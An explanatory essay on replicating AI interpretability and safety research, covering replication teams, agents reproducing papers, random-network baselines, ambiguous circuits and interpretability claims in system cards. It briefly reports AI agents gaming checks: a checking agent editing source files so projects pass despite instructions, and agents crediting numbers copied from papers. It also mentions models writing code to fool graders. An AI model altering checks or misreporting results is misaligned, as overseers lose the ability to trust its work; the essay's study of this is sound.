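Second Look Research is a small organisation that works specifically on AI safety. Lan and colleagues describe its aim as producing open-source replications of interpretability and safety research in one place. It has run a summer fellowship to do this, and participants often found that published code was incomplete or used different settings from the paper. It also plans to rerun its replications on new models, for up to about $5,000 each.

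The founder of a team that replicates AI safety papers describes its method in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*. The team writes the experiment from scratch, following the paper exactly, and then looks for weaknesses the paper does not mention. If the result does not replicate, the team contacts the authors, because the mistake could equally be its own. If they still disagree, the team publishes the authors' comments with its report. The founder expects most replications to succeed with at most a couple of very minor problems.

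The team favours papers that have shaped public debate, that other research depends on, or that seem unlikely to replicate. These are good reasons to choose a paper, but picking papers that seem unlikely to replicate means the team's failure rate would be higher than the field's. Readers of the founder's post suggested that AI companies may already replicate important safety findings internally. The founder doubted this, and added that unpublished replications would not help anyone outside the companies.

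AI agents can take over some of the work. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents their 100 NeurIPS papers and fixed in advance which number each agent had to reproduce and how close it had to get. The papers covered machine learning in general. The best agent's success rate depended on what the authors had released:

| Authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
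| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

These differences suggest that releasing more material helps, but the three groups contain different papers, and some results may have been harder to reproduce for other reasons. An agent that has to train a model or write its code also has more chances to make mistakes.

An agent's failure to reproduce a paper is weak evidence against it. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so the agents usually gave up early. Their most common error was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. None of the four agents used a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which might do better. In an earlier project, Edward Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the original code.

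An agent's reported success also needs checking. Salunkhe and colleagues used a separate model to trace every reported number to the run that produced it, and gave no credit for numbers copied from the paper. The organisers of the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge told their AI judge not to trust the agents' own assessments, and rechecked every claim that a paper was wrong. In early versions of MechEvalAgent, the checking agent sometimes edited the source files so that a project would pass, despite instructions not to.

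*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes *Faraday*, an agent trained to replicate papers. Each of its 310 tasks, drawn from 100 papers, requires the agent to recreate a figure that the researchers have removed. Because papers often leave out details, the researchers train the agent to infer what is missing. This skill is useful for testing whether a result is real, but a successful replication may depend on good guesses. The agent should therefore list every detail it had to supply, which the original authors could then add to their record.

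## How missing details and failed replications should change trust in a mechanism

How far a missing detail should reduce trust depends on what the study claims. Interpretability studies make claims of roughly four strengths, shown here for the invented truth probe:

| Claim | Example | Omissions that damage it most |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | A probe can read truth from layer 14 | Labelling rule, data split, how the team chose the layer, baseline score |
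| A component affects the output | Changing a direction in layer 14 changes which statements the model endorses | Replacement value or steering strength, comparison prompts, output measure |
| This is the mechanism | The model uses this direction to judge truth | Search rule and threshold, other candidates tried and how they scored |
| The mechanism is general | Language models judge truth this way | Other models and prompts tried, including failures; seeds and training data |

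A missing detail usually undermines the claim it bears on and any stronger claims, but not weaker ones. For example, a team can show that a probe reads truth from a model without knowing anything about the model's training data. Evidence for one claim also often fails to support a stronger one. Joshi and colleagues point to probes that predict a behaviour accurately even though steering along the same direction does not reliably change it.

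If a paper doesn't report what values it substituted for neurons' activations, readers can mistake a modest causal finding for the discovery of a mechanism. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The same neurons also mattered for reworded and new questions, which suggests that they store knowledge about capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the preference did not change. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model needs, with no sign that it removed information about a particular city.

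Yavuz started from a public demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Its researchers removed 18 "Lion King" neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model then answered a riddle with "Simba" instead of "Scar". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without these neurons and 0.91 without 18 random ones, which is good evidence that the group affects the answer. However, Yavuz, who did not test these 18 neurons, says the public account does not explain what value replaced the neurons' activations or why the group has 18 members, so readers cannot tell whether the neurons carry information about the film.

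### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change a reader's trust. The example below is only an illustration, with made-up inputs.

Suppose a reader thinks that a proposed mechanism has a 0.3 probability of being real. If it is real, the experiment has a 0.9 chance of a positive result. If it is not, the chance is 0.05. After a positive result, the probability is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

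Now suppose that the team could have tried ten independent analyses and reported only the one that worked. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40, and the result becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.40) ≈ 0.49

The possibility of unreported analyses has cut the probability from 0.89 to 0.49, although nobody has shown that the team did anything wrong. The 0.49 is slightly too low, because ten attempts would also give a real mechanism more chances to show up, but correcting for that raises it to at most 0.52. Analyses of the same data also tend to succeed or fail together, which would put the chance of a false positive between 0.05 and 0.40. But a team may have far more than ten options, as Mahale's thousands of circuit specifications show.

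How much a replication changes these figures depends on how likely its result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose that when the claim is true of the original model, a test on another model still has a 0.6 chance of failing, because models differ. A test on the same model, with full settings and fresh prompts, has only a 0.1 chance of failing. Suppose also that when the claim is false, either test has a 0.95 chance of failing.

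| New evidence | Starting from 0.49 | Starting from 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on another model | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Failure on the same model, full settings, fresh prompts | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Success on another model | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Success on the same model, full settings, fresh prompts | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Same code and data give the same number again | 0.49 | 0.89 |

Failing to replicate a result on another model is weak evidence about the original model, so the forum study that found no concept injection on Llama 3.1 405B should hardly change anyone's view of Claude, even if no other result on Llama conflicted with it. Successful replication on another model is much more informative, because a false claim would rarely replicate.

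Missing settings make a claim less credible at first, but they also make a failed replication weaker evidence against it. If the replicators have to guess the layer and the threshold, they might fail half the time even when the mechanism is real. A failure on the same model would then lower the probability that it is real from 0.49 to 0.34 instead of 0.09.

In this example, rerunning the original code should not change trust in the mechanism. Suppose the team tried ten thresholds and one gave a positive result by luck. The published code contains that threshold and the published data contain the same accidental pattern, so a rerun will give a positive result whether or not the mechanism is real. New prompts can expose the lucky choice, because a threshold that works by luck on one sample usually won't work on another.

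Testing on new prompts does not help if the method gives convincing results even when the mechanism is absent. If it did so for 80% of systems without the mechanism, a positive result would only raise the probability that the mechanism exists from 0.30 to 0.33, and replications with the same method would probably repeat the error.

### Convincing explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the name for cases where an interpretability method produces an explanation of a network known to contain no relevant mechanism, and cites examples from most families of methods.

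An early check of this kind tested saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of an image that determined a classifier's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compares a trained network's maps with those the same network gives after its weights are randomised, either all at once or one layer at a time. If a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, its explanation is the two weights, so changing the weights should change the explanation. A second check used networks trained on random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed, and the others produced very similar maps whether or not the network had learned anything useful.

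In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. For each SAE, they scored the automatic labels of 100 features. In many settings, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes.

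Features from a random network are probably easy to label because the network still gives each token a consistent vector, which lets an SAE find features that respond to a single token. In a control where every token received a new random vector each time it appeared, the label scores fell to near chance. Features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not of random ones. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers routinely compare SAEs with random baselines and measure how abstract the features are.

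Causal methods can fail in the same way. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and look for activations that correspond to its intermediate values. They then swap those values between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. A map links the activations to the algorithm, and researchers usually restrict it to linear functions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction and proves that, under fairly weak conditions, some map will then match any network to any algorithm. In an experiment on the indirect-object task, non-linear maps matched randomly initialised language models to the proposed algorithm with 100% accuracy.

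The kind of map is an essential detail, because a perfect match through a linear map is very different evidence from one through a large nonlinear network. The map's complexity may also be informative, because Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough as the models received more training.

*The Dead Salmons* proposes a general test. The researcher runs the whole method on *B* randomised copies of the network and counts the number, *k*, that score at least as well as the real one:

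p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

If three of 100 copies do as well, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies the test to probes on BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places. Probes on the model's input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. Adding random layers on top reduced this to about 38%, and probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers.

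These results undermine the inference that training built a representation of sentiment, but not the claim that the information is present. The words of a review carry its sentiment, and a random network can preserve enough about them for a probe to use. Other comparisons, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained checkpoint, test different claims, so researchers have to report which one they used.

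The test does not remove every false finding. At a threshold of 0.05, about one random network in 20 would still pass, and a team that tests every layer needs a stricter threshold. Outsiders can add the comparison if the model is open-weight and they know the original settings.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it and whether it contains unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Those that programmers had built into a model met the criteria, as expected, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

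### When full disclosure leaves the mechanism undecided

An explanation that beats a random network may still not be the only one that fits. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available evidence cannot determine a unique value, and a mechanism can also be non-identifiable.

*The Dead Salmons* gives a small example. A network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher sets everything outside it to 0. A circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces the network perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

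Another experiment can settle the question. If the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it does not include A. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the circuit with only A, so only the circuit with both components remains. Publishing every detail of the original test would not have been enough, because that test could not distinguish the three circuits. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

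Even a tiny network can have a very large number of competing explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network perfectly, with an average of about 536 logical interpretations each. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them, both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

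When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, so larger models that perform many tasks might be less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues could not search such models exhaustively, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits. Preferring simple explanations still left more than one candidate.

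Yavuz found a similar ambiguity in language models by testing all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The questions required two steps, such as naming the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the three models favour the simpler question's answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the change. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, but Yavuz chose the cutoff between high and low confidence after seeing some of the data. Replacing the activations with those from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption.

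This ambiguity limits what replication can achieve. Suppose two incompatible mechanisms predict the same results and each gets half of the 0.3 in the worked example. One positive result raises their combined probability to 0.89, or about 0.44 each. Further successes bring the total closer to 1, but neither mechanism can rise above 0.5 until somebody runs an experiment for which they predict different results.

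While several explanations still fit the evidence, researchers can claim only what those explanations share. For circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select. The resulting description is more stable, but it can omit a backup route that only some runs find.

### The dispute over group composition

The dispute that led Lan and colleagues to call for auditing was about a network small enough to study completely. Five objects have 120 permutations, or possible reorderings, and applying two in succession always has the same effect as applying one of the 120. The network has one hidden layer, and it has to take two permutations and output the one that combines them.

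Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks trained to combine permutations do so by multiplying matrices. Each permutation has a matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The theory's predictions explained 84.8% of the variation in one network's output scores, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. Different networks used different sets of matrices, so Chughtai and colleagues claimed that the networks shared only the general method.

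Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup precisely but reached a different conclusion. In their account, neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to fifth place. A neuron for that set assigns each of the two input permutations a value from −4 to 4, and the values sum to zero exactly when the combined permutation belongs to the set. Enough such neurons, each covering a different set, can identify the answer.

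The later study found that most of the earlier evidence was consistent with both accounts. The researchers could not find the matrix multiplication itself, except in the simple case that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. They also changed the network in ways that their own theory predicted would help or harm it, and the results matched those predictions.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each team had described part of the same structure. The networks apply the matrices to a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange among themselves. For one common type of matrix, there are five such vectors, one for each object. A neuron built from these vectors depends on the matrices, as Chughtai's team observed, and gives the same value to every permutation in a coset, as Stander's team did.

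The new account also explained why networks in the first paper had learned one type of four-dimensional matrix more often than another that looked equally complex. The more common type needs at least 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs at least 100.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a computer program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. Trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives the exact accuracy, but if an explanation captures the network's structure, its program can skip most of that work and still guarantee high accuracy. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every pair. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of the networks. Wu and colleagues do not treat this as a refutation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices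 that may have been too pessimistic.

They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network where the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. An experiment that succeeds whether or not an explanation is right should hardly change a reader's trust in that explanation, even if the experiment is causal and reproducible.

Lan and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to inconsistent methods. The first two teams studied the same task with the same architecture, but they looked for different structures and chose different tests, so a fuller list of settings would not have resolved the conflict.

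Openness helped in other ways. Chughtai's team published its code and a demonstration notebook, and described its experiment fully enough for Stander's team to recreate it, which ruled out a different setup as the cause of the disagreement. Stander's team also published its code, described its interventions and stated which earlier findings it could not replicate, which gave the third team specific points to investigate. The third team found the solution by noticing a new pattern in the weights and devising a stricter test. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), a later mathematical study, describes part of its construction as essentially equivalent to the third team's main claim. The third team still explains only about half of its networks, which it could tell because its proofs failed on the others.

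### Interpretability evidence in system cards

Some decisions about AI models now rest partly on interpretability evidence. When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and safety test results. Recent cards include claims based on readings of activations, such as the claim that a model viewed its workaround for a permission as legitimate.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues measured whether tools of this kind help to predict how a model will behave when someone edits its prompt. They built an automated system called CHIVE, which samples 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because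 a function's parameters had misleading names.

The researchers then gave a second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and one proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools to read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to answer questions about activations, or one trained to describe them in words. No tool improved the predictions for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predicting agents, even after several attempts to make the agents use the tools better.

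The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the transcript, but they almost never indicated that one caused the other. Of the four claims, they supported the one that information is present, but the task was to decide what affects the output.

The study does not show that the statements in system cards are wrong. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, while system cards often discuss more complicated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have clearer internal representations. The cards also tend to describe what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that such statements often imply a causal claim. For example, learning that a model thought a workaround was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have used it otherwise.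 They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive until an experiment tests them. They also suggest that system cards separate what the transcript already shows from what only the tools revealed, which most case studies do not do.

The evidence needed to rely on a mechanism depends on the decision, and releasing a model requires stronger evidence than running another test. Suppose wrongly relying on a mechanism would do nine times as much harm as rightly relying on it would do good. A developer should then rely on it only if the probability that it is real exceeds 0.9. In the worked example, the single positive result gives a probability of 0.89, just below that threshold, and allowing for possible unreported analyses lowers it to 0.49. A 0.49 chance that a model contains a mechanism for deception is still ample reason to investigate further.

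### Tools that work without an agreed mechanism

Some researchers take the pragmatic view that an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control a model, whether or not it identifies a unique mechanism. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They also describe a dispute over a method for finding causal alignments, which critics argued could misrepresent the mechanism by activating normally dormant pathways. Defenders replied in part that the method still allowed prediction and control.

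Practical successes support this view. Joshi and colleagues mention steering vectors that make models refuse requests, and concepts extracted from a chess program that improved the play of grandmasters. A grandmaster who plays better after studying such a concept does not need to know whether the program had other ways to compute it. Similarly, a company that uses a probe only as an alarm needs evidence that the probe works on the company's own traffic, but does not need to know whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

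This removes the need for some disclosures, but users of the alarm still need to know how often it misses a case or goes off falsely, on which prompts, and at what threshold. They need a comparison with a simpler method too. *The Dead Salmons* points out that a test of usefulness can also mislead if it has no baseline. Joshi and colleagues add that a causal account can help predict when a tool will stop working. Without one, a team has to keep testing the tool as its use changes.

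CHIVE tests the tools' usefulness by measuring only whether they improve predictions, not whether their account of the mechanism is right. All three tools failed this test, although each had helped in earlier auditing exercises on fine-tuned models. Another result from the same study supports the pragmatic view. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's data to train two Qwen models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on a type of question absent from the training data, without anyone having to identify a mechanism.
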